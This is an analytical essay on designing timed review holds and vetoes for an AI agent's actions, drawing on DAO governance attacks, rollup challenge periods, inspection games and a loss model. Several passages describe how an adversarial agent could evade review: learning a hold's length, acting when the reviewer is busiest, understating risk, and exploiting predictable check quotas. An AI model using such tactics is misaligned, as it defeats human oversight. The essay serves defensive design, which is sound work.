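| Weakness | Example at the firm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unstaffed hours | A hold ends at night | Count only hours when a reviewer is on duty |
| Overloaded queue | Requests expire before the manager reaches them | Stop the clock, or the agent, when the backlog passes a set size |
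| Limits per action | The manager reviews refunds over £100, but 50 refunds of £90 go out unseen | Add up the amounts by agent, recipient and day |
| Harm after the window | A supplier's new bank details look harmless until next month's payment | Review the first payment that relies on the change |
| Change after approval | Someone edits a refund that the manager has approved | Tie the approval to the exact content and check again at release |
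| Emergency route | An "urgent" label skips the hold | Let the fast route stop actions but not start them, or give it a reviewer of its own |

Several of these weaknesses have already cost money in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run projects on a blockchain and let the holders of a digital token vote on proposals. Many DAOs wait a set time before a proposal takes effect. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) examined 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. Fourteen involved control of a large share of the tokens, and nine exploited how people read and vote on proposals. Only nine exploited faulty code, which security audits mostly look for.

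Synthetify, a finance project whose DAO had been inactive for months, had a seven-day voting period. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, and nobody else voted on any of them. A harmful proposal then passed in the same way, and the attacker withdrew the DAO's funds. A 14-day voting period would probably have made no difference, because a proposal could pass with only its author's vote and a series of unanswered proposals didn't trigger an alarm. A firm running an AI agent could avoid both faults by pausing the agent after, say, three requests in a row go unanswered.

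In 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, another blockchain project, approved an attacker's proposal that looked like one they had accepted before. The attacker then replaced the approved code with a harmful version. This was an extreme case of a stale approval. Checking that the code still matched what people had voted for would have stopped it.

### Beanstalk's 24-hour wait

Beanstalk issued a digital currency on the Ethereum blockchain and let its users vote on changes to its software. According to the security company Halborn, it also had an emergency route that let a change take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the vote. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used this route to drain the project's reserves. Halborn puts the loss at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the assets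 stolen from users at about $77 million.

The harmful proposal was public for the whole day but "apparently went unnoticed", according to Halborn. Feichtinger and colleagues report that it claimed to donate money to Ukraine. Even someone who read it might not have worried, because it didn't yet have the votes to pass. The attacker got those votes only after the wait, by buying tokens with a very short loan. Beanstalk's rules gave newly acquired tokens full voting power at once, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), and the proposal's change took effect immediately.

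The 24 hours therefore came before the decision, which left no time to review the decision before it took effect. A longer wait would have given people more time to notice the proposal but would still have ended before the votes arrived. Beanstalk could have avoided this by starting the delay after the vote, or by counting only tokens that people had held since before the proposal. The firm would make the same mistake if its one-hour hold started when the agent drafted a refund and the agent could still change the amount at the end of the hour.

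Beanstalk's developers paused the system after the attack. The project later added a human safeguard, a wallet whose payments several people must approve.

A waiting period can work if someone raises the alarm and enough people respond. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project, and proposed taking control of its remaining assets. One of the founders asked people to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later a second attacker arrived with more tokens than the defenders could outvote. The defenders could only threaten to pass their own proposal, which would lock the assets away forever. The second attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape partly to luck. In the DAOs they studied, on average only about 5% of all tokens were used in a vote, so few people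 may be watching during a public waiting period.

### Why some blockchain systems wait a week

The longest-running debate about a publicly known delay concerns optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions outside Ethereum to save money. A participant posts a claim about the result, and Ethereum accepts it unless someone disputes it during a challenge period, usually about a week. This is a timed veto that anyone can use. The three leading rollups held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

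People often assume that the week is the time needed to settle a dispute. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, from an organisation that rates rollups, explains that most of it allows for an attack in which the majority of those who run Ethereum block the honest side's messages:

- one day to detect the attack
- five days to agree on and install a new version of Ethereum that excludes the attackers
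- one day to settle the dispute

These are estimates, because nobody has had to carry out such a response. A reader who replied to L2BEAT called the total somewhat arbitrary and pointed out that the Ethereum community took nearly a month to agree on its response to a large theft in 2016.

L2BEAT has since lowered its minimum to five days for rollups that still rely partly on trusted people. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* allots one day to overcoming bribery and four to network failures, which is eight times the longest failure expected from Ethereum's history. The minimum no longer allows for a hostile majority, because L2BEAT reasoned that these rollups already accept a more likely danger, a security council that can change the software instantly. A long delay adds little protection if an adversary has an easier way around it.

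The update also describes a mistake in how one rollup, Arbitrum One, measured time. Its developers had set the period as a number of Ethereum blocks, assuming that each took 13 seconds. When the time per block fell to 12 seconds, the period shrank to six days and eight hours. An operator who sets a hold as a number of agent steps could similarly end up with a shorter hold after switching to a faster model.

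Berger and colleagues calculated what it costs to block a dispute by bribery. Suppose the defender has to get N messages into Ethereum and the period contains T blocks, each with room for one of them. She divides her budget, D, equally and offers D/N for each message. The attacker has to match that offer in every block that leaves her message out, and has to do so until too few blocks remain for her to finish. The attacker wins only if:

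attacker's budget ≥ D × (T − N + 1) ÷ N

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a dispute takes up to 60 messages. If the attacker can spend $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held, the defender needs about $12 million. With a one-day period of 7,200 blocks, the defender would need $84 million. A longer period is more expensive to block, even though the attacker knows its length. The calculation assumes that whoever assembles each block takes the higher offer, so it doesn't cover a hostile majority.

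Extra time also gives a defender more chances to submit a dispute. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) explains that an attacker's chance of blocking a dispute for the whole period falls exponentially as the period gets longer. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being blocked, the chance that all of them fail is 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for 50. At the firm, ten more unstaffed hours overnight add no chances, because the manager is absent the whole time.

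A fixed deadline can also fail when the whole system is busy. Lotem, Azouvi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sliding window challenge process for congestion detection* that competition for space on a blockchain can keep a response out until its deadline has passed. The firm has a similar problem when its review queue grows faster than the manager can read.

*Reducing challenge times in rollups* describes an automatic test for blocked messages that would have allowed a shorter wait when there was no sign of trouble. L2BEAT lists a similar test by the computer scientist Ed Felten and notes that work on it ended in 2024 because of a possible attack. One difficulty was that an adversary could wait for a favourable moment before starting.

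### How long an adversary can drag out a dispute

Some adversaries want to prolong the delay instead of escaping it. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, by Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, describes how the early rules of the company's Arbitrum system allowed this. Under the 2018 design, a participant willing to lose a deposit each time could make false claims forever, and the system would never finalise a result. The 2020 version guaranteed an eventual result, but it settled many of the disputes one after another. An attacker who gave up N deposits could cause a delay of roughly N challenge periods, or about ten weeks for ten deposits. To limit the risk, the company let only an approved group make or dispute claims.

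Its replacement, BoLD, sets a maximum. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, require each side to commit to a complete record of the computation as well as the final result. Only one record is correct, so a single honest participant can defend it against every false claim at the same time. The two sides repeatedly halve the part they disagree about until one step remains, and Ethereum checks that step itself. The whole dispute ends within:

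2 × (longest total time an attacker can block messages + time needed to make all the moves)

The first term in the brackets is about a week and the second is several hours. The limit does not depend on how many deposits the attacker gives up. With eight false claims, an alternative design by the company Cartesi could take five weeks in the worst case, compared with two weeks for BoLD, but it keeps the honest side's fees lower as the number of false claims grows. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, BoLD now allows two periods of 6.4 days and two more days in which a security council can step in, for a total of about 15 days.

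An agent can drag out a review by resubmitting a rejected request. If each new version of a refund request gets its own ten-minute review, 30 versions take up five hours of a manager's day. She could limit the whole task to, say, three versions and cancel the refund if she rejects the third.

Many rollups also use a "chess clock", which counts down a participant's time only on that participant's turn. If the manager asks the agent to explain a refund, her review window should likewise pause until the agent answers. Otherwise a slow answer could use up her time.

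### Someone has to be watching

A challenge period needs only one honest participant to dispute a false claim, but checking costs money and usually finds nothing. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that opening Arbitrum's disputes to everyone gave nobody a reason to check claims. Participants must repeat the computation and lock up a large deposit, and they typically earn nothing while every claim is correct.

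Paying people to check creates another problem, because one operator can register under many names and do the work only once. In a model where the total reward doesn't shrink as more names join, and each operator uses only one name, the number of independent operators can't exceed:

1 + 2 × cost of an extra name ÷ cost of running the computation

For Arbitrum One, this gives a maximum of two under the standard settings. Making each extra name more expensive raises the maximum to 29. A firm that runs five copies of the same automated checker has a similar problem, since all five may miss the same harmful action.

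Rewarding people only when they catch something can also fail. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) considers systems that pay the reward out of the cheat's deposit. If only the first person to report the fraud is paid, the cheat's partner can report it first and recover much of the money. Honest checkers then lose what they spent on checking. Sharing the reward among everyone who reports the fraud works better, provided the system also destroys part of the deposit.

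Suppose the deposit is £10,000, and ten people each spend £200 on checking. Four of them are working with the cheat, and the system should make the cheat's group lose at least £7,000. Any total reward from £2,000 to £7,500 works. A smaller reward wouldn't cover everyone's costs, and a larger one would leave the cheat's group losing less than £7,000, because the cheat's partners recover 40% of it.

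A system can also test whether people are paying attention. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes software that occasionally picks a participant at random and asks for two values that only someone who had done the computation would know. A participant who doesn't answer in time loses money. In Lee's model, testing in fewer than 1% of rounds, with fines under $1,000, was enough to keep everyone checking. The model assumes that all participants have the same costs and respond only to money. The firm could likewise tell the manager how often to expect planted refunds, as long as she couldn't recognise them.

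### Secret, random and known delays

If the firm kept the length of its hold secret, the agent would learn it by timing harmless requests, and colleagues would find it harder to plan around the wait. The agent couldn't learn the length of a random hold this way, but randomness can hurt the reviewer more than the adversary. If the manager needs 45 minutes, a fixed one-hour hold is always long enough. A hold chosen uniformly between zero and two hours has the same average but is too short 37.5% of the time.

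Randomness is more useful for choosing what to review when there isn't time to review everything. Suppose the manager can carefully check one refund in four. If she always checks the largest ones, an adversary can keep its refunds small. If software picks a quarter of all refunds at random after the agent has fixed the details, each one has a 25% chance of review. In the earlier example, that chance is enough to deter an adversary who knows the rate, as long as she catches more than 80% of the harmful refunds she checks.

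Game theorists have studied this choice in "inspection games", where an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who gains by breaking a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checks, the other side obeys and the checks seem wasteful, but if the inspector stops checking, the other side can again gain by breaking the rule. Both sides therefore act at random, and some violations still happen.

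The inspector does better by committing in advance to a random plan. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspected party then obeys for as long as any inspections remain. The firm should therefore avoid a fixed daily number of checks. If the manager does 25 a day and has finished by noon, an agent that can count them can predict that its actions that afternoon will go unchecked.

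Random checks deter harm but don't prevent most of it. An adversary that doesn't care about being caught would still get at least three-quarters of its refunds through. The firm should review every email that could expose a customer's details, using a hold that still works when the agent knows its exact length. It can keep random checks for small refunds, where it can tolerate missing a few.

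## How long the window should be

Random checks may be enough for the firm's small refunds, but a hold on the emails needs a definite length. A longer hold gives the manager more time to find a mistake, but it also delays every sound action. The best length is the point at which one more minute of delay does as much harm as it prevents. That point can be calculated with a small model. The model's numbers are invented or borrowed, so it only illustrates how to choose a length.

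### The model

The model covers a timed veto and uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- H is the harm it does, in pounds.
- c is the cost of waiting, in pounds per minute.
- q is the reviewer's catch rate when she has as much time as she needs.
- r is the rate at which she finds the problems she is able to catch. If she needs 10 minutes on average, r is 0.1 per minute.

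The simplest assumption about r is that her chance of finding the problem in the next minute stays the same however long she has been looking. The chance that she finds a catchable problem within T minutes is then 1 − e^(−rT). At an average of 10 minutes, she finds 63% of these problems within 10 minutes, 86% within 20 and 95% within 30. The expected loss from a hold of T minutes is:

expected loss = pH × (1 − q(1 − e^(−rT))) + cT

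The first part is the harm that gets past her, and the second is the cost of the wait. After T minutes, one more minute prevents harm worth about q × r × pH × e^(−rT) and costs c. The benefit of each extra minute shrinks as T grows, so the loss is lowest when the two are equal:

q × r × pH × e^(−rT) = c

Solving for T gives the best wait:

T = (1/r) × ln(q × r × pH ÷ c)

If q × r × pH is no larger than c, even the first minute of waiting does more harm than it prevents, so the best wait is zero.

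### The best wait for three reviewers

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of doing £10,000 of damage, and waiting costs £1 a minute. Without a hold, the expected loss, pH, is £100.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Average time to find a problem | Best wait | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 10 minutes | 23 minutes | £33.03 |
| Person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | £99.47 |
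| Automated checker | 89% | 1 second | 9 seconds | £11.16 |

The catch rates of 13.6% and 89% come from a single test by Anthropic on coding commands, and the review times are invented. With those figures, the inattentive person's review saves about 50p. The checker misses 11% of harmful actions but still beats the perfect reviewer because it adds almost no delay.

A catch rate also depends on the test. Versions of the same checker caught 83% of dangerous actions in an early test by Anthropic and 93% in a later one by Apollo Research. In the model, raising the catch rate from 83% to 93% changes the best wait by about a tenth of a second but cuts the expected loss from £17 to £7. An operator with a fast checker should therefore improve its accuracy rather than adjust the window.

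Running the checker first also changes how long it is worth waiting for a person. The checker leaves £11 of expected harm, so even if the reviewer were perfect, it would be worth waiting only about one minute, which would save 5p. If pH were £1,000, the checker would leave £110 of expected harm, and waiting a further 24 minutes for the person would cut that to £34.

The model overstates the value of short waits because it assumes that the reviewer starts looking at once. The firm's manager took almost three minutes to notice the alert about the emails. If nobody looks for the first three minutes, the perfect reviewer's best window grows to 26 minutes and is still well worth having. The inattentive person's window would have to be six minutes, and the extra waiting would cost £3, more than the 50p saving. The firm would do better with no hold than with a short one that nobody uses.

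The length of the wait depends only weakly on the harm. For a reviewer who needs 10 minutes on average, each doubling of pH adds only about seven minutes, because by then she has already found most of what she will find.

### When to stop testing software

Okumoto and Goel worked out the same trade-off in 1980 for software companies deciding when to stop testing a program and release it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate the model. A program contains an expected number of faults, a, and testers find each one at rate b. A fault costs more to fix after release than before, and testing costs money every week. The best time to release is:

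(1/b) × ln(a × b × extra cost of a late fix ÷ weekly cost of testing)

This is the formula for the best wait, with a in place of p × q and b in place of r. Suppose a program has 100 faults, testers find each at a rate of 5% a week, fixing a fault after release costs an extra £1,000, and testing costs £500 a week. The company should test for 46 weeks and will find about 90 of the faults in that time. If testing is expensive enough, the best plan is to release the program untested.

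Okumoto and Goel also cap the wait at the useful life of the software. If late fixes are so expensive that the formula gives a longer wait than this, the company shouldn't release the program. Likewise, if the best wait for an agent's action is longer than the action would remain useful, the operator should forbid the action.

A company can estimate b from the faults its testers have already found, but there is no such record for a single refund. The firm could instead use the planted mistakes it already needs to test its reviewers. If the manager catches 16 of 20 planted refunds, after 10 minutes on average, then q is roughly 0.8 and r is roughly 0.1. With only 20 tests, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

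### The value of putting off an irreversible choice

Economists reached a related result by asking when to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that nobody can reverse and whose future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. Someone who preserves the land now can still develop it later, after learning more, but someone who develops it now has no choice left. The value of keeping the choice open is:

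average result of choosing after learning − result of the choice that looks best now

This value can't be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Analysts who replace an uncertain future with its average leave this value out, a mistake Fisher admits making.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the wait brings information. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point: there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the model of the review window, this is the case where r is zero. If nobody reads the queued emails, the firm learns nothing, however long it holds them.

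Arrow and Fisher's approach also includes the option of never acting, which the window model leaves out. Suppose the same action still has a 1% chance of causing £10,000 of damage, but the firm's gain if the action is sound varies. The perfect reviewer holds the action for 23 minutes.

| Gain if the action is sound | Average result of acting at once | Average result with the hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
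| £150 | £48.50 | £115.47 | Hold |
| £50 | −£50.50 | £16.47 | Hold |
| £20 | −£80.20 | −£13.23 | Don't act |

The hold matters most in the middle row, where the action is worth taking with a hold but not without one. In the last row, the hold cuts the average loss from £80.20 to £13.23, but the firm still loses money. An action is worth taking only if its average gain exceeds the lowest expected loss possible with any window.

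### The firm's three actions

The table below applies the model to the deletion, refunds and emails. It assumes that the manager starts checking at once, catches 80% of mistakes, and takes 10 minutes on average to find one. Each minute of waiting costs 1p per record or customer. The error rates and costs are also invented, though those for refunds and emails match the earlier example about unanswered requests.

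| Action | Chance of a mistake | Harm per mistake | Best wait | Expected loss with no wait | Expected loss with best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a record, with a saved copy | 7% | £1 | None | £0.07 | £0.07 |
| Delete a record, without a copy | 7% | £200 | 47 minutes | £14.00 | £3.37 |
| Refund a customer | 2% | £80 | 25 minutes | £1.60 | £0.67 |
| Email a customer's details | 2% | £2,000 | 58 minutes | £40.00 | £8.68 |

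Saving a copy of the records before deleting them reduces the expected loss to 7p, which is lower than any wait achieves without a copy. With the copy saved, the deletion can do so little harm that the best wait is zero.

Batch size doesn't change the best wait as long as the time to find a mistake stays the same. Forty refunds carry 40 times the expected harm of one, but holding them also costs 40 times as much, so the best wait is still 25 minutes. If the manager needs 20 minutes to find a mistake among 40 refunds, the best wait rises to 37 minutes.

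The best refund window also changes fairly little if the estimate of her catch rate is wrong. It would be 22 minutes if the true rate were 58%, and 27 minutes if it were 92%.

For the emails, the hour's wait leaves an expected loss of £8.68, of which £8 comes from mistakes she wouldn't catch even with unlimited time. An email explaining a refund is unlikely to be worth that much to the firm, so by the test above, the firm shouldn't send it in this form. It could instead send every customer the same short message without personal details. With nothing private to reveal, the emails would need a much shorter hold, mainly to catch mistakes in the wording.

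### Harms too large or too uncertain to price

Suppose an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £100 million of damage, and waiting costs £1 a minute. With the same manager, the formula gives a wait of 90 minutes, after which the expected loss is still about £20,100. Nearly all of this comes from the 20% of mistakes that she can't catch. A longer window won't help her catch these, so to reduce the loss the operator has to raise the catch rate, for example with a second reviewer who looks for different problems, or limit the damage the agent can do.

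An average can also mislead when one accident would bankrupt the company. Losses across thousands of small refunds should come out near the average, but a bankrupt company can't make up its loss on later transactions.

Uncertainty about the size of the harm is easier to handle, because waiting too long usually costs less than waiting too little. Suppose the firm doesn't know whether pH is £100 or £10,000. If a perfect reviewer needs 10 minutes on average and waiting costs £1 a minute, the best wait is 23 minutes in the first case and 69 minutes in the second.

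| Wait chosen | Extra loss if pH is £100 | Extra loss if pH is £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | None | £944 |
| 69 minutes | £36 | None |

The firm should choose the longer wait unless it is almost certain that the harm is small. The OECD adds that waiting can still be useful when nobody knows the probabilities, if the delay reveals something about them. For example, a manager who has never seen an agent merge two customer accounts could hold the first few merges for a day and check what else they would change, which would give her some basis for estimating p and H.

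### Costs that jump at a deadline

In the model, every minute of waiting costs the same, but in practice the cost often jumps. Suppose a supplier charges the firm a £50 late fee if a payment leaves after 17:00, and the agent proposes the payment at 16:45. With pH at £100 and the perfect reviewer, the usual 23-minute wait would end at 17:08, and the total expected loss would be £83. Releasing the payment just before 17:00 would reduce the expected loss to £37.

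When the usual best wait runs past a deadline, the firm only has to compare these two times. If the late fee were less than about £4, the firm would do better to pay it and wait the full 23 minutes. Having the agent propose payments earlier in the day is better still, because it avoids the choice.

A fixed schedule can also allow a longer window. If the payment provider sends refunds to customers' banks only once a day, at 18:00, a refund proposed at noon can stay in the firm's queue until shortly before then and still reach the bank at the same time. The manager gets almost six hours to review it, far more than the formula would allow at a penny a minute.

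### A reviewer with many requests

In practice, r depends on how many other requests the manager has to review. In the simple queue model used earlier, the time to an answer follows the same pattern as the model of the window, and r equals her spare capacity. If she can handle 30 requests an hour and catches every mistake she reaches, with pH at £100 and waiting at £1 a minute, the best waits are:

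| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Best wait | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | £17 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 23 minutes | £33 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 32 minutes | £52 |
| 29 | 1 hour | 31 minutes | £91 |

The best wait grows with the queue at first, then starts to shrink between 27 and 29 requests an hour, because each extra minute prevents so little harm. Above about 29.4 requests an hour, the formula gives a wait of zero. That is the cheapest choice for a firm that can't change anything else, but the expected loss would then be the full £100 per request. Hiring a second reviewer would be worth far more than adjusting the window.

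Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a formula of the same shape for how long a person should spend checking a piece of AI output. In their version, waiting does more harm as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their calculations, making risky drafts more common lengthened the queue and raised the lowest risk at which a draft was worth checking from 11% to 33%. By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error would get 46 minutes of attention with the shorter queue and 13 with the longer one. The model includes no fatigue or carelessness. The reviewer checks less, even though the work is riskier, because each minute she spends delays more drafts.

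A firm with one reviewer and several agents also can't set the best wait for each action separately. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that need missing information and can either search for it or ask a person they share. They proved that no rule that scores each agent on its own is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. But they assume that the person's answers are always correct, which would be a poor assumption about a reviewer who has already approved dozens of commands.

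If the manager can't review everything, the firm must decide what share of actions to send her. When each action stands alone, the firm should send all of them if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that errors spread when one unreviewed action builds on another, so the harm per action grows with the unreviewed share. In its example, reviewing about a fifth of actions is cheapest even when the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review. When the basic harm is four-fifths of that cost, the best share to review is about 92%.

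### An adversary who picks the moment

An adversary can lower r by acting when the manager is busiest. If she then needs 100 minutes on average to find a problem, the formula sets the wait to zero, because each minute of waiting costs £1 and prevents at most £1 of harm. A firm that followed the formula would therefore remove the hold just when the adversary acts.

The model goes wrong because it treats p as fixed, whereas an adversary is more likely to act when the chance of being caught is low. In the earlier deterrence example, an adversary held back if that chance was above 20%. The shortest hold that achieves a required chance of catching it, d, is:

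T = (1/r) × ln(q ÷ (q − d))

For a perfect reviewer who needs 100 minutes on average, a 20% chance requires a hold of 22 minutes, so the ordinary 23-minute hold is just long enough. Counting only direct costs, the expected loss at that hour is £102 with the hold and £100 without it, but the hold removes the adversary's reason to act.

If the manager catches only 80% of the problems she has time to find, the hold has to last 29 minutes. With a catch rate of 13.6%, no hold is long enough, because the chance of catching the adversary never reaches 20%. The same is true when nobody is on duty and r is zero.

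### When a fixed minimum or a ban is better

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies software that works alongside people. It distinguishes delays that are fixed, calculated from a measurement, or held until another party acknowledges the action. The best wait in the model is a calculated delay. It suits frequent, modest risks that the firm has records of, such as those from small refunds.

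If the delay depends on the agent's own estimate of an action's risk, the agent can shorten its wait by describing a large refund as routine. The firm should therefore calculate the delay from facts the agent can't alter, such as the amount and whether the recipient is new.

A fixed minimum hold is safer when an adversary might be involved or when a busy queue would otherwise push the hold towards zero. The firm should set the minimum for the worst-staffed hour, when r is lowest, and let the formula lengthen the hold but not shorten it. If customers won't tolerate a minimum that long, the firm can raise r by slowing the agent down or adding a reviewer.

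If the firm couldn't tolerate an action's harm even once, the action shouldn't go ahead just because the manager hasn't objected, however long the window is. It needs a gate, so that it happens only if she approves it. She may still approve some mistakes, and a ban is better if the harm from those would outweigh the action's value, or if nobody available could recognise the harm.

Anthropic uses a ban of this kind in Claude Code. The automated checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode. An organisation can also add its own rules, which hold even when one of its users asks for the action. The firm could similarly forbid its agent to change a supplier's bank details. Such changes are rare, so the firm loses little by having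 a person make them by hand after calling the supplier.
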